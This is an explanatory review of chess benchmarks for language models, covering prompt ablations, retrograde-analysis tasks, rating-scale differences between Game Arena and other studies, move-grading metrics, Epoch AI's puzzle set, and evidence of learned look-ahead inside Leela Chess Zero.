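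A score near 50% can also be misleading, because a model that draws almost every game scores about the same as one that wins half and loses half. Qwen2.5-Max drew 29 of its 30 games and lost one. Its games averaged 197 half-moves out of a maximum of 200, so it followed the rules and the format almost perfectly but made no progress toward checkmate.

In an engine analysis of individual moves, GPT-4.1 Mini chose Stockfish's best move 4.1% of the time, about what random choice would give with 25 legal moves. It blundered on 31.3% of its moves, meaning that those moves lowered its estimated chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points. o4-mini at medium reasoning played better, choosing the best move 19.5% of the time and blundering on 4.2% of its moves.

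Kolasani and colleagues tested the better reasoning models against Dragon 1, a chess engine with adjustable strength. Its weakest level plays at about 250 Elo on the Chess.com scale, and each further level adds 125 points. The strongest model in these games, o3 at its low reasoning setting, was rated 758, compared with 611 for the average Chess.com player.

o3's estimated rating of 758 combines results that imply very different ratings. By the Elo formula, its score of 81.8% against level 1 implies a rating of about 510, its 71.9% against level 5 about 910, and its 3.0% against level 10 about 770. (The official estimate then adds 35 points because the model always had Black.) With about 33 games per level, chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 400 points. Timeouts may be part of the reason, since Kolasani and colleagues counted them as losses in the engine games. If the model times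 out in a fixed share of games, its implied rating drops most against weak opponents, whom it would otherwise beat. The 758 therefore describes the whole system, including its time limit, and probably understates how well o3 chose its moves.

### Supplying the board, the moves and the history

The most useful part of *LLM CHESS* is its ablations, experiments that change one component at a time. Kolasani and colleagues repeated the games against the random mover using two models at their low reasoning settings and 30 games per condition.

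| Condition | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Standard set-up | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Prompt always includes the board | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Prompt always includes the legal moves | 68.3% | 93.3% |
| Prompt includes both; moving is the only action | 71.7% | 96.7% |
| Board as FEN | 63.3% | 95.0% |
| Board as FEN, no legal moves available | 36.7% | 86.7% |
| Standard set-up plus earlier moves | 75.0% | 76.7% |

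The standard error of a score over 30 games is about 5 points for o4-mini's mix of wins and draws, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

Putting the board and the legal moves in the prompt, instead of letting o4-mini request them at any time, raised its score by 23 points. Its knowledge of chess was the same in both conditions, but the extra steps of deciding what to request, reading the reply and then moving were enough to reduce a competent player's score to a mediocre one.

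Withholding the list of legal moves tests whether a model can work them out. The condition without the list also used FEN, which records castling and en passant rights that the text picture leaves out, so the fair comparison is with the FEN row. By that comparison, Grok 3 Mini lost 27 points without the list and o4-mini lost 8. Grok 3 Mini clearly depended on the list, but o4-mini's drop is small enough to be partly chance. The paper's main text reports a gain of more than 10 points for o4-mini because it uses the standard set-up as the baseline, but the appendix makes the correct comparison.

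Including the game's earlier moves in the prompt barely changed o4-mini's score, but it lowered the model's blunder rate from 11.2% to 1.6% and Grok 3 Mini's from 9.1% to 3.5%. This effect was less expected, since the position alone should be enough to choose a move. The move list may have served as a second description of the position, or it may have made the prompt look more like the game records in the training data. The results are consistent with both explanations.

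Another experiment comes close to isolating the effect of the answer format. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned well but often broke the instructions. Kolasani and colleagues teamed each of them with two copies of GPT-4.1 Mini. All three team members proposed a move, and a GPT-4.1 model combined the proposals into the final answer. All games then ran to a proper end, and the score rose from 32.3% to 62.9% with DeepSeek-R1 and from 41.9% to 78.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4.1 Mini never won a game in similar teams without a reasoning model, so the reasoning models probably already had most of the added strength but lost games because their replies were badly formed.

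All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. By October 2026, illegal moves had become uncommon for many inexpensive models when the prompt listed the legal moves, but these models still had difficulty choosing good ones.

### The rules in reverse

A model could do well on ordinary chess questions because its training text contains so many of them. *RetroChessBench* (Pricope, 2026) therefore keeps the rules of chess unchanged but tests retrograde analysis, in which a solver receives a position and works out how it arose. Pricope took or adapted the benchmark's 12 tasks from published chess problems.

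Seven tasks ask for a complete game that reaches the given position after an exact number of half-moves, between 35 and 60. A program replays the answer, and any legal game of the right length earns full marks, while a game two half-moves too long earns nothing. Four other tasks ask for the last 5, 6, 36 or 40 half-moves, and the solver has to show that *every* legal history leading to the position ends with those moves. The remaining task has two possible last moves, a pawn capturing either a rook or a knight on c8 and promoting to a rook. Both moves are b7c8r in UCI notation, so the answer also has to name the captured piece.

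Pricope tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its high reasoning setting, with two attempts per task in each condition.

| Result | Without tools | With code execution |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers, all tasks | 2 of 24 | 6 of 24 |
| Games of the exact length | 0 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Correct forced endings | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Forced endings with a complete proof | 2 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Both possible last moves | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

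The average score, which includes partial credit for proofs, was 14.75% without tools and 27.19% with code.

These rates exaggerate the model's weakness because Pricope chose ten of the twelve tasks after seeing the model's earlier results. In the original screening of 58 tasks, the model gave an acceptable final answer in 39 of 116 attempts without tools, or about a third. The selection also distorts the comparison between the two columns, because the attempts without tools include those that led Pricope to pick the tasks. The attempts with code would probably have looked better even if the code had been useless. Replaying a game is an exact check, but the scores for proofs depend partly on a grader from the same model family as the solver.

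One error involved a rule that the model could evidently apply in ordinary play but misapplied when reasoning backward. Black's king, on b8, had to capture a bishop on b7, and the model ruled this out because White's queen attacked b8. But a king may start its turn in check as long as its move gets it out of check. The website ChessBench rated the same model at the same setting at 1531 in ordinary play, a level that is hard to reach without applying this rule.

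Another task required a game of 45 half-moves. The model produced one of 47, along with an argument that nothing shorter was possible because a pawn on g6 would block a bishop on its way from e8 to h5. The mistake was to treat the pawn as a permanent obstacle. In the published solution, the bishop crosses g6 before the pawn gets there, and the pawn then captures it on h5.

Pricope suggests that such failures may come from a shortage of worked retrograde solutions in the training data, but did not measure this. Composers also designed these problems to challenge experts, and a person who knows all the rules can still fail to find a game of exactly 45 half-moves. Failing to solve one is therefore only weak evidence that a model can't apply the rules, and a written argument that misstates what the rules allow is much stronger evidence.

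### What the prompt brings out

Elicitation means finding the conditions under which a model shows what it can do. Some of the best-known early examples come from chess. The 2023 LessWrong post *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* described a simple way to address the illegal moves ChatGPT was then notorious for. When the prompt told the model to repeat all the moves of the game before each new one, it played recognizable chess well into the middle of the game.

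In 2024, the blogger Dynomight reported in *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess* that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an older OpenAI model, beat Stockfish's weakest setting while newer chat models lost. The older model continues a text instead of answering messages, so the prompt can be an unfinished game in PGN, the format in which games appear in training data. That may explain its success, but the models also differed in their training, and OpenAI may have included more chess games for this one. A follow-up post gave better evidence that the prompt matters by comparing prompts on the same model. GPT-4o played considerably better when it had to repeat the whole game before giving its move.

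Repeating the moves adds no information, since they are already in the prompt, but it may help because the model then produces its move as the continuation of a game record. Kolasani and colleagues object that such findings often rest on a few models, completing PGN text, or idealized prompts. The models in these posts are also long out of date.

*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) examines how much newer models still gain from a better prompt. It applies six automatic prompt optimization methods to eight models, starting from a one-sentence instruction to find the best move. Depending on the method, the software rewrites the instruction, adds solved examples, or does both, and keeps what works on 559 training puzzles. Another 559 puzzles serve as the test. Each prompt supplies the FEN and the legal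 moves, so the test mainly measures how well a model chooses a move. A puzzle counts as solved only if the model finds all of its one to five moves.

| Model | Solved, starting prompt | Solved, best optimized prompt | Illegal moves, starting prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 5.8% | 5.9% | 1.1% |
| Jev 1.13 | 7.3% | 9.3%* | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.5% | 10.4%* | 0.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.6% | 12.3% | 2.5% |
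| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.5% | 16.3%* | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3% | 33.9%* | 4.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.7% | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor | 31.9% | 32.7% | 9.0% |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant gain. Lesort and colleagues ran 43 such comparisons without correcting for their number, so about two would be significant by chance. The gain for DeepSeek V4 Pro is the least certain because it was significant with only one of six methods.

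Most of these models are inexpensive, and the researchers kept the models' reasoning short where they could. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a stronger model that proposed prompts for the others, solved 55.4% of the puzzles with the plain starting instruction. Jev 1.13 selects one of the legal moves instead of writing text, so it can't break the format or make an illegal move. It still solved only 7.3% of the puzzles and failed the rest by choosing bad legal moves.

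The largest improvement, 7.6 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, came from short prompts made up mostly of solved examples. Prompt optimization otherwise did little, and one method that only added examples lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's score from 31.7% to 23.2%. Prompts that worked well for one model also didn't reliably help others. The best prompt for Flash Lite made five of the seven other models worse, while the best one for Jev 1.13 improved all seven others.

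Lesort and colleagues then tested whether three of the improved models also played better. In each game, the model played up to ten moves against Stockfish from one of ten standard positions. The average loss per move, compared with Stockfish's best move, did not fall significantly for any of the models. Qwen3.8 27B, which was shown the legal moves, attempted no illegal ones with its original prompt, but Stockfish still checkmated it within those ten moves in 14 of 30 games. With the optimized prompt, this happened in 9 of 30 games, a difference that could be due to chance.

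### How far the prompt can excuse a failure

A failed test shows that a model did not apply its knowledge under one particular prompt, not that it lacks the knowledge. Giving o4-mini information in the prompt that it could have requested raised its score from 73% to 97%, so the lower score did not measure its chess knowledge.

This defense could make any claim of knowledge impossible to refute, since there is always another prompt to try, but a systematic search limits it. Lesort and colleagues made 141 optimization runs, and four of the eight models showed no significant gain. Most puzzles rated above 2200 remained unsolved. If these models had a large reserve of tactical skill that the right instruction could bring out, some of the methods should have found it. However, the search wasn't exhaustive. Jev 1.13's prompt raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score to 17.6%, higher than any prompt the software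 had developed for DeepSeek itself.

Not every model is sensitive to wording. When Wen and colleagues changed the sample answers in their prompts, Claude 3.5 Haiku stayed at 14.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash moved by less than a point. Supplying the piece list helped both models much more. A critic who blames a failure on the prompt should therefore be able to name a change that would fix it, so that others can test that change.

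The content of a successful prompt also matters. A request to repeat the game adds no new information, so any improvement comes from the model's own abilities. If a model makes legal moves only when given a list of them, the defense fails for that rule, because a program applied the rule and the model only copied the result. Solved examples fall in between, since they may help the model use what it has already learned or teach it something new.

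The prompt does little to explain the errors in *RetroChessBench*. Pricope gave GPT-6 Astra the position both as FEN and as an image, and the answer format was undemanding. Without tools, the model used a median of about 42,000 tokens per answer, most of which it could spend on reasoning. It still wrongly claimed that a king could not have started its turn on an attacked square. A different prompt might have prevented this mistake, but a person who fully understood the rule would not have needed one.

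## How well language models play, and how it is measured

In August 2025, OpenAI's o3 won a public chess tournament between language models, and the news site Chessdom gave its estimated human rating as 1686. A later ranking by the tournament's organizers puts o3 at 1009. Kolasani and colleagues, who ran it at its low reasoning setting, rated it 758. The highest and lowest of these ratings for the same model are 928 points apart, a gap at which the Elo formula gives the stronger player an expected score of 99.5% against the weaker one.

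Published ratings for a language model can differ without any of them being wrong. A rating depends not only on the model but also on its opponents, its prompt and the rules for bad replies, which vary widely between tests. *Mixture of Masters* reviews 13 papers on chess language models, of which only five estimate a rating, split about evenly between three rating systems. The review concludes that these results can't be fairly compared with one another or with ratings on Lichess or Chess.com.

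### The published results

The tournament was part of Kaggle Game Arena, a platform where language models play games against each other. Google DeepMind and Kaggle, which Google owns, run the platform. The knockout tournament was an exhibition. According to Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, the ranking comes from a separate all-play-all competition. Under that competition's chess rules, described in *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), each pair of models plays 40 games, 20 with each color. Every turn, the model receives the position as FEN and the earlier moves as PGN, but no list of legal moves.

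Game Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to the results. Each language model i has a strength γ(i), and

P(i beats j) = γ(i) / (γ(i) + γ(j)), with rating R(i) = 400 × log10 γ(i) + constant.

This is the Elo formula in another form. The results determine only the differences between ratings, so the organizers fix the scale by setting the weakest model's rating to 0. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) extends the ranking to 39 models, including some of the newest.

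Bhaskar and colleagues, at Princeton, played language models against eight chess engines whose ratings they had calibrated to the Lichess scale. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in more than 800 games under four modes of play. One opponent was Maia-1100, an engine that imitates amateur human players. No language model beat it, and some lost to an opponent that moved at random.

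The website ChessBench also rates language models, and Pricope quotes its rating of 1531 for GPT-6 Astra. *ChessBench: Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Adequate Internal Model of the Chessboard* (2026) gives further figures, but the table omits them because they come from a machine-written summary signed "Claude.ai". The summary also treats illegal moves as proof that a model has lost track of the board, although a model can also make them by misapplying a rule.

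| Source and date | Model | Result | Scale | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhaskar and colleagues, October 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning | 2201 | Lichess, through engines | 32 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 2071 | | 32 |
| | GPT-5.6 Luna, high reasoning | 1822 | | 32 |
| Plomecka and colleagues, November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1648 | Weakest of 39 models = 0 | Varies by pair |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 1437 | | |
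| | Gemini 4 Argon | 1372 | | |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1315 | | |
| Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, models of February 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1325 | Weakest model = 0 | 40 per pair |
| | o3 | 1009 | | |
| | GPT-5.2 | 933 | | |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | | |
| Chessdom on Game Arena, August 2025 | o3 | 1686 | Estimated human rating | 40 or more per pair |
| | Grok 4 | 1395 | | |
| ChessBench, from Pricope, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning | 1531 | ChessBench's own | Not given |
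| Liu and colleagues, July 2026 | 13 models | None beat Maia-1100 | No common rating | Over 800 in all |

GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon have chess ratings, though Game Arena's figures aren't on a human rating scale. Astra's 95% interval is 1400 to 1467 and Argon's is 1334 to 1406, so Astra is probably stronger, but the intervals overlap slightly. Claude Opus 5.5 has no confirmed rating.

The ChessArena result covers older models than the Princeton ratings do, which helps explain why the two seem inconsistent. Liu and colleagues had already posted their paper in September 2025, with the same number of models, whereas Bhaskar and colleagues tested models from 2026.

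### Where a thousand points can come from

The choice of zero explains most of the largest gaps between rating lists. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a rating of 2201 in the Princeton games and 1315 in Game Arena, but Game Arena sets its weakest model at zero. Adding a weaker model would raise every other rating without any change in play. The 10-point difference between Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is not meaningful, because the two ratings come from lists with different weakest models. Differences within one list are meaningful, so Astra's 122-point lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview implies an expected score of 67% against it.

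Using a human rating scale doesn't remove the problem, because there are several such scales. *Can LLMs Play Chess?*, by Saplin, notes that the ratings in *LLM CHESS* refer to players on Chess.com. Game Arena's organizers estimate external ratings by matching models against several levels of Stockfish and using a rating list for engines, and they warn that the estimates are less reliable outside the range of those levels. *CHSM8* (2026), which tests a small chess model against a weakened Stockfish, describes Stockfish's rating setting as a reproducible engine calibration rather than a FIDE or Lichess rating. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists a rating of 1869 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on another leaderboard.

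The Princeton study gives median Lichess blitz ratings of 2730 for grandmasters and 2470 for FIDE Masters, a lower title. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating of 2201 would make it a strong player, though about 270 points below the typical FIDE Master. People earn blitz ratings in games of a few minutes, while the language models ran with high reasoning budgets, so the comparison doesn't show how Gemini would do against the same people if they had more time to think.

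Forfeits for illegal moves can alone lower a model's rating by hundreds of Elo points. Suppose a model scores 75% in the games it completes, which would put it 191 points above its opponents. If it forfeits a third of all its games, its overall score falls to 50% and its rating is the same as theirs.

How often a model forfeits depends on how many retries it gets after an illegal move. Game Arena allows three, so a model forfeits only after four illegal replies to the same position. If each reply had a 5% chance of being illegal, independently of the others, the model would forfeit about one 40-move game in 4,000. Without retries, it would forfeit 87% of such games. Real errors are not independent, since a model that misreads the board may repeat the same illegal move four times, but retries still prevent many forfeits. Game Arena also does not explain why a move was illegal, so the model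 has to find the mistake itself.

Tests also differ in which replies they count as illegal. Game Arena's program accepts small notation errors, including ambiguous moves such as "Nd2" when two knights can reach d2. The program in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* rejects ambiguous moves and counts every unreadable answer as an illegal move. In that paper, 2.64% of all answers were unreadable, but the share was 14.4% for Claude Opus and 0.07% for GPT-4o. Using the illegal-move rate to measure chess knowledge would therefore underrate Claude Opus in particular.

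Supplying the legal moves also changes the task. In Kolasani and colleagues' experiments, removing the list lowered o4-mini's score by 8 percentage points and Grok 3 Mini's by 27, but both drops equal about 190 rating points under the Elo formula because o4-mini started from a much higher score. With 30 games per condition, this is only a rough estimate. *CHSM8* goes further than supplying a list by having a chess program track the board and let the model score only legal moves, so the model's rating includes no penalty for illegal moves.

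Reasoning budgets also differ between evaluations. Bhaskar and colleagues used the high setting throughout, Game Arena uses each provider's default, and the 758 for o3 comes from the low setting. A larger budget can reduce unreadable answers as well as improve the choice of move. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization*, the share of unreadable answers from GPT-5 fell from 0.67% with minimal reasoning to 0.07% with moderate reasoning. The opponents and rules also differed between o3's evaluations, so it is impossible to tell how much of the variation in its results comes from the reasoning setting.

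### How far 32 games can go

Bhaskar and colleagues had each model play only four games against each of the eight engines, because games with the best models are expensive. They report that a game with GPT-5.6 Sol often cost more than $15. Against each engine, a model played two games from one standard opening and two from another, taking each color once per opening.

The engines' ratings ran from 1978 to 2865. By the Elo formula, Gemini's rating of 2201 corresponds to an expected score of about 10.3 points in those 32 games, and Sol's rating of 2071 to about 7.5. Gemini's lead of 130 rating points is therefore worth about three game points. If there were no draws, each rating would have a standard error of about 90 rating points, and the standard error of the difference would be about as large as the lead. Draws reduce this uncertainty somewhat. The games show that both models play far better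 than a beginner, but not which of them is stronger.

The choice of engines adds to the uncertainty. Four of the eight are rated above 2590, and a player rated 2201 should score less than one point in total from the 16 games against them. Half of the games therefore provide little information about Gemini's exact strength. The smaller language model C1-4B lost all 32 of its games. The Elo formula alone can't produce its published rating of 514 from a score of zero, and the paper marks the rating with an asterisk as a special case.

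Game Arena uses a different method to limit the number of games. Its scheduler starts with the same target number of games for every pair of models and lowers the target once the fitted ratings give more than 95% confidence about which of the two is stronger. The remaining games go to pairs that are still close. Plomecka and colleagues report that this saved about 62% of the matches across the platform's ten games. The resulting ranking isn't tied to any human rating scale.

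### Grading individual moves

A result gives one piece of information per game, whereas an engine can grade every move. The most common measure is centipawn loss, which a post on Lichess about tests of language models defines as the difference between the evaluation of the original position and that of the new one. From the point of view of the player who moves,

loss = evaluation after the best move − evaluation after the move played.

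If the best move keeps an advantage of 30 centipawns and the move played leaves the player 120 behind, the loss is 150. The average centipawn loss is the mean of these losses over a player's moves in a game.

Average centipawn loss can hide the move that decided the game. A player who makes 39 perfect moves and then loses 900 centipawns by blundering a queen has an average loss of 22.5 over 40 moves. A player who loses 22 or 23 centipawns on every move has the same average but may never make a clear mistake. The average also depends on the positions, since almost anyone will have a low loss in a game full of forced recaptures.

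Measuring the loss in winning chances accounts for centipawns mattering less once a game is decided. With Lichess's conversion, a drop from +1,000 to +900 centipawns lowers the winning chances by about one percentage point, while a drop from +50 to −50 lowers them by nine. Bhaskar and colleagues use this kind of scale and define a mistake as a move that lowers the expected win rate by at least 10 percentage points compared with Stockfish's best move. From a level position, that would be about 110 centipawns on Lichess's conversion. A loss of 9 points therefore doesn't count as a mistake, but the threshold keeps tiny differences between good moves from affecting the score.

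Another measure is the share of moves that match the engine's first choice, which understates a model's strength where several moves are about equally good. Bhaskar and colleagues compared QUEEN, their language model that takes information from a Leela Chess Zero network, with Leela on 1,000 positions selected to have at least five moves within three percentage points of the best. QUEEN chose Leela's first move in only 46.2% of them and one of Leela's next four moves in another 39.1%, even though its estimated rating is 2697, close to that of a typical grandmaster on Lichess.

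### A good first move and a sound line

Bhaskar and colleagues also asked each model for the line it expected after its move, including the opponent's replies. They report the share of positions in which the first move is not a mistake and the share in which no move in the line is a mistake. They used 1,000 tactical puzzles, where a single sequence of moves gains an advantage, and 1,000 general positions from human games.

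| Model | Puzzles: first move | Puzzles: whole line | General: first move | General: whole line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.9% | 65.1% | 86.8% | 61.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% | 66.9% | 89.0% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 53.5% | 35.6% | 73.6% | 47.1% |
| QUEEN | 91.6% | 68.8% | 97.1% | 66.6% |

In 168 of the 1,000 puzzles, Sol found an acceptable first move and then wrote a line that contained a mistake. In these cases it may have recognized a familiar pattern, such as a typical sacrifice, without calculating the follow-up. A test that grades only the first move would count all 168 as successes.

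The gap is weaker evidence about calculation than it seems, partly because small errors accumulate. When Sol's first move was good, the rest of its line was free of mistakes 79% of the time. If the line had four further moves, a 94% chance of each being sound would produce that figure. A low error rate at each later move could therefore explain the 79% without Sol's calculation breaking down after the first move.

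The prompt asked for a principal line without fixing its length, so a model could raise its score by stopping early. A mistake late in a long line could lower the score even if the tactic had already succeeded, and a weak reply for the opponent counted as much as a weak move for the model's own side.

QUEEN has the best first moves and the best lines of the four models, but also the largest gap between the two, at 22.8 points on the puzzles and 30.5 on the general positions. Since its lines are the best, the gap probably reflects a chess network that is especially good at suggesting first moves, rather than poor calculation. The whole-line score is therefore more informative than the gap.

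Even a flawless line doesn't prove that a model calculated it before choosing the first move. The model may have chosen the move and worked out a continuation afterwards, or the puzzle may have been in its training data. Bhaskar and colleagues kept the test positions out of QUEEN's training data, but they couldn't control what Sol and Gemini were trained on.

### Epoch AI's new puzzles

Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) reduces the risk of recall by using positions that appear in no other source. A program plays the first six moves by each side at random, and Stockfish continues the game at a randomly chosen strength. Stockfish at full strength then searches the game for positions in which one move was clearly best and the weaker player missed it. The program removes positions where the best move simply captures an undefended piece or takes a valuable piece with a less valuable one. About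 one game in five yields a usable position, and the benchmark has 100 of them.

The model receives the position as FEN and must give one move as a starting square and a destination. It scores a point only if the move exactly matches Stockfish's choice. Scoring by agreement with an engine can mark other good moves wrong, but this is less of a problem here because each position has a single best move. A correct answer still doesn't show whether the model saw why the move works. The Princeton results suggest that models may give a sizeable share of their correct answers without seeing why.

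When Epoch AI published the benchmark in December 2025, no frontier model had reached 40%. A model that scores 40 out of 100 has a 95% interval of about 31% to 50%, so differences of a few points between models are not reliable.

On October 14, 2026, Epoch AI released version 2 and repeated the test with every model it could. Generality Labs, a company that audits benchmarks, reviewed the puzzles that month and rated them "Verified", but found several faults. In version 1, a language model read the answers and compared them with the key, which caused a negligible number of errors. More seriously, several versions of Claude often used up their token budget without submitting a move. Generality Labs recommended reporting these cases separately from wrong moves, and also criticized undocumented changes between runs.

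In Version 2, the model submits its move through a tool, and a program checks whether the move exactly matches the answer key. If a reply stops at the model's own length limit, the program prompts it to continue. A model that uses up its million-token budget must answer immediately at its lowest reasoning effort. One remaining fault is that Epoch AI kept too few records to establish which version of Stockfish produced the answer key.

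Epoch AI says the new scores are broadly similar to the old ones but not exactly comparable, and it no longer shows the old ones. Its description of the benchmark doesn't include the leading score on version 2, and the December 2025 figure is too old to use instead.

Five people each tried 20 puzzles without an engine. Their ratings come from the US Chess Federation, except for player E's, which comes from Chess.com.

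| Player | Rating | Correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2400 | 15 of 20 | 53–89% |
| B | 2035 | 15 of 20 | 53–89% |
| C | 2265 | 10 of 20 | 30–70% |
| D | 1700 | 9 of 19 | 27–68% |
| E | 2000 | 8 of 20 | 22–61% |

Player D's total is 19 because Epoch AI excluded a puzzle whose solution the player had accidentally seen. The intervals use Wilson's formula, which works better than the simplest method for small samples. With p for the share correct, n for the number of puzzles and z = 1.96, the limits are

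(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

For 15 of 20, this gives (0.846 ± 0.213) / 1.192, or 53% to 89%. A player with that score might be able to solve anywhere from just over half of such puzzles to almost nine in ten. All five intervals overlap, and the scores don't follow the order of the ratings, since player B matched player A and beat player C.

The baseline therefore doesn't show whether a model that scores 60% is better or worse than a strong club player. Quoting only the two best results also overstates human performance, because the best of five scores is partly luck. But the human scores are also biased downward, because the players' samples were harder than the full set, on which AI models score an average of 5.4 percentage points higher than on those samples. Where Epoch AI has a figure for time, the players spent only two to seven minutes on each puzzle, and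 they might have done better with more.

### Does strong play show planning?

Game Arena's organizers describe chess as a test of planning and search. To score models on such abilities, Plomecka and colleagues asked 15 AI researchers to rate, from 0 to 5, how much each game on the platform demands each ability. They then combined these ratings with each model's results to produce a profile of its skills. A model that wins at chess gets credit for planning because the raters judged that chess requires it. The profile can't show whether the model won by planning, because the calculation doesn't include how it chose its moves.

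Kelly (2026), a Google DeepMind product manager, makes nearly the opposite claim in the post *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, that language models, much like people, rely on pattern recognition and "intuition" instead of calculating by brute force. The evidence is that the written reasoning of Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash mentions familiar ideas such as pawn structure and king safety. But a model can mention king safety and still choose its move in some other way. The post also contrasts the models with Stockfish, which searches millions of positions per second, but it doesn't address the possibility that a model calculates a few lines carefully.

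A complete game soon reaches positions that appear in no recorded game, so recall alone can't explain the best results, but it may still be enough for the opening. In Game Arena, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found that Stockfish's estimates of winning chances were similar early on for models of very different strength but diverged in the middle of the game. This would happen if all the models knew the standard openings, but it would also happen without any recall, because small errors take time to add up. Game Arena's second chess mode starts from 20 popular openings, which adds variety but doesn't rule out recall, because those are the openings a model is most likely to have seen.

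Pattern recognition is harder to exclude. The Leela network inside QUEEN plays at a near-superhuman level without a search program, so a system could reach a rating of 2201 without ever writing out a line of moves. Sol gave sound lines in 65.1% of the puzzles, so it can probably follow a position several moves ahead. But a model could also produce such a line one move at a time, by choosing a natural-looking move in each new position without comparing alternatives.

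## Look-ahead inside a network that answers in one step

Some chess networks take a position and return a move after a single forward pass, without writing out any reasoning or line of moves. Any use of later moves therefore has to happen in their activations. Researchers have looked for this mainly in Leela Chess Zero, which takes a board position as input and is not a language model. These experiments show what a neural network can learn to do within one forward pass, but not that any language model does the same.

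### Four explanations of a good move

Suppose a network gives up a knight and then delivers checkmate on its next turn. It may have chosen the sacrifice by pattern recognition, because the position resembles others in which such a move won. It may instead have used look-ahead, in which the later checkmate influences the choice, or search, in which the network also explicitly compares this line with others.

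The network acquired its skill through amortized planning. An engine searched millions of positions in advance, and training compressed the results into the network's weights, its fixed parameters.

| Explanation | What it predicts about activations |
|---|---|
| Pattern recognition | They encode features of the current position; no specific later move affects the choice |
| Look-ahead | They encode later moves, and disturbing this information changes the present move |
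| Search | They encode several lines, and some later step compares how the lines turn out |
| Amortized planning | Nothing specific, since it concerns training |

A network trained on search results could reproduce them by using stored patterns, looking ahead, or running its own search. Such networks are often called "searchless", which only means that they run without an outside search program.

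### Strong play without a search program

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, a Google DeepMind team tested how much of an engine's strength a network can acquire in this way. The team had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in positions from 10 million Lichess games, spending 50 milliseconds on each estimate. They used the resulting 15.3 billion examples to train a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the estimate from a position's FEN string and a move.

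To play, a program runs the network once for each legal move, about 30 times per position, and chooses the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. The program does not play out the opponent's replies.

| System | Search program | Tournament rating | Complete puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270-million-parameter network | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela, policy network only | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
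| Leela, 400 search simulations | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

The network also reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against people, a grandmaster's level, but only 2299 against bots. A critical blog post, *Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search*, quotes two of the team's explanations for the gap. People resign lost games, whereas bots play on and sometimes avoid losing because the network is indecisive. Bots may also punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

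Recall of exact positions can't explain the puzzle results, since only 1.33% of the 10,000 starting positions occurred in the training data. The network has to play every move of a puzzle's solution, but it receives the new position each time, so it can solve a long puzzle by finding one good move after another. The puzzle score is therefore not a direct test of planning, and a high score could come from look-ahead or from a very large stock of patterns.

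More careful tests of behavior face the same difficulty. In *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator on three million chess puzzles to mark the best move on a picture of the board. The model found the right first move in 56.0% of new puzzles and 46.3% of those with sacrifices. Copying the move from the most similar training position was right in 18.6% and 16.4%. When the researchers altered one piece so that the best move changed, the model found the new best move 39.5% of the time, compared with 6.7% for copying. The model's choices clearly depend on details of the position, but so would those of a good pattern recognizer that doesn't look ahead.

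Their training experiments give more evidence about how look-ahead might arise. Trained on the same 400,000 puzzles, a model that learned to draw the whole solution found 24.6% of first moves, and one that learned only first moves found 21.4%. In a path-finding task, the correct choice between two corridors depended on a single distant wall. The model trained only on first steps ignored walls more than two cells away, while the one trained on whole routes used walls up to twelve cells away. Training on later moves can therefore make a network's current choice depend on more distant consequences.

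### How Leela was tested

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines activations in Leela's policy network with the search program removed. The policy network assigns a probability to every legal move in one forward pass. A slightly smaller version has a rating above 2600 on Lichess without search. The network studied in the paper learned from searches that an earlier Leela had run, so it too is a case of amortized planning.

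The network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters. At each layer it keeps a separate list of 768 activations for each of the 64 squares, and its final score for a move depends only on the lists for the move's starting square and destination. The researchers guessed that it would also store information about later moves in the lists for the squares those moves involve.

Many chess positions need no calculation, so they looked for ones that probably do. They began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known best line of at least three half-moves. In such a line, the player makes the first and third half-moves and the opponent makes the second. They then filtered the puzzles with the help of a much weaker network of 390,000 parameters:

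- They discarded a puzzle if the weak network gave more than 10% probability to any of the player's correct moves.
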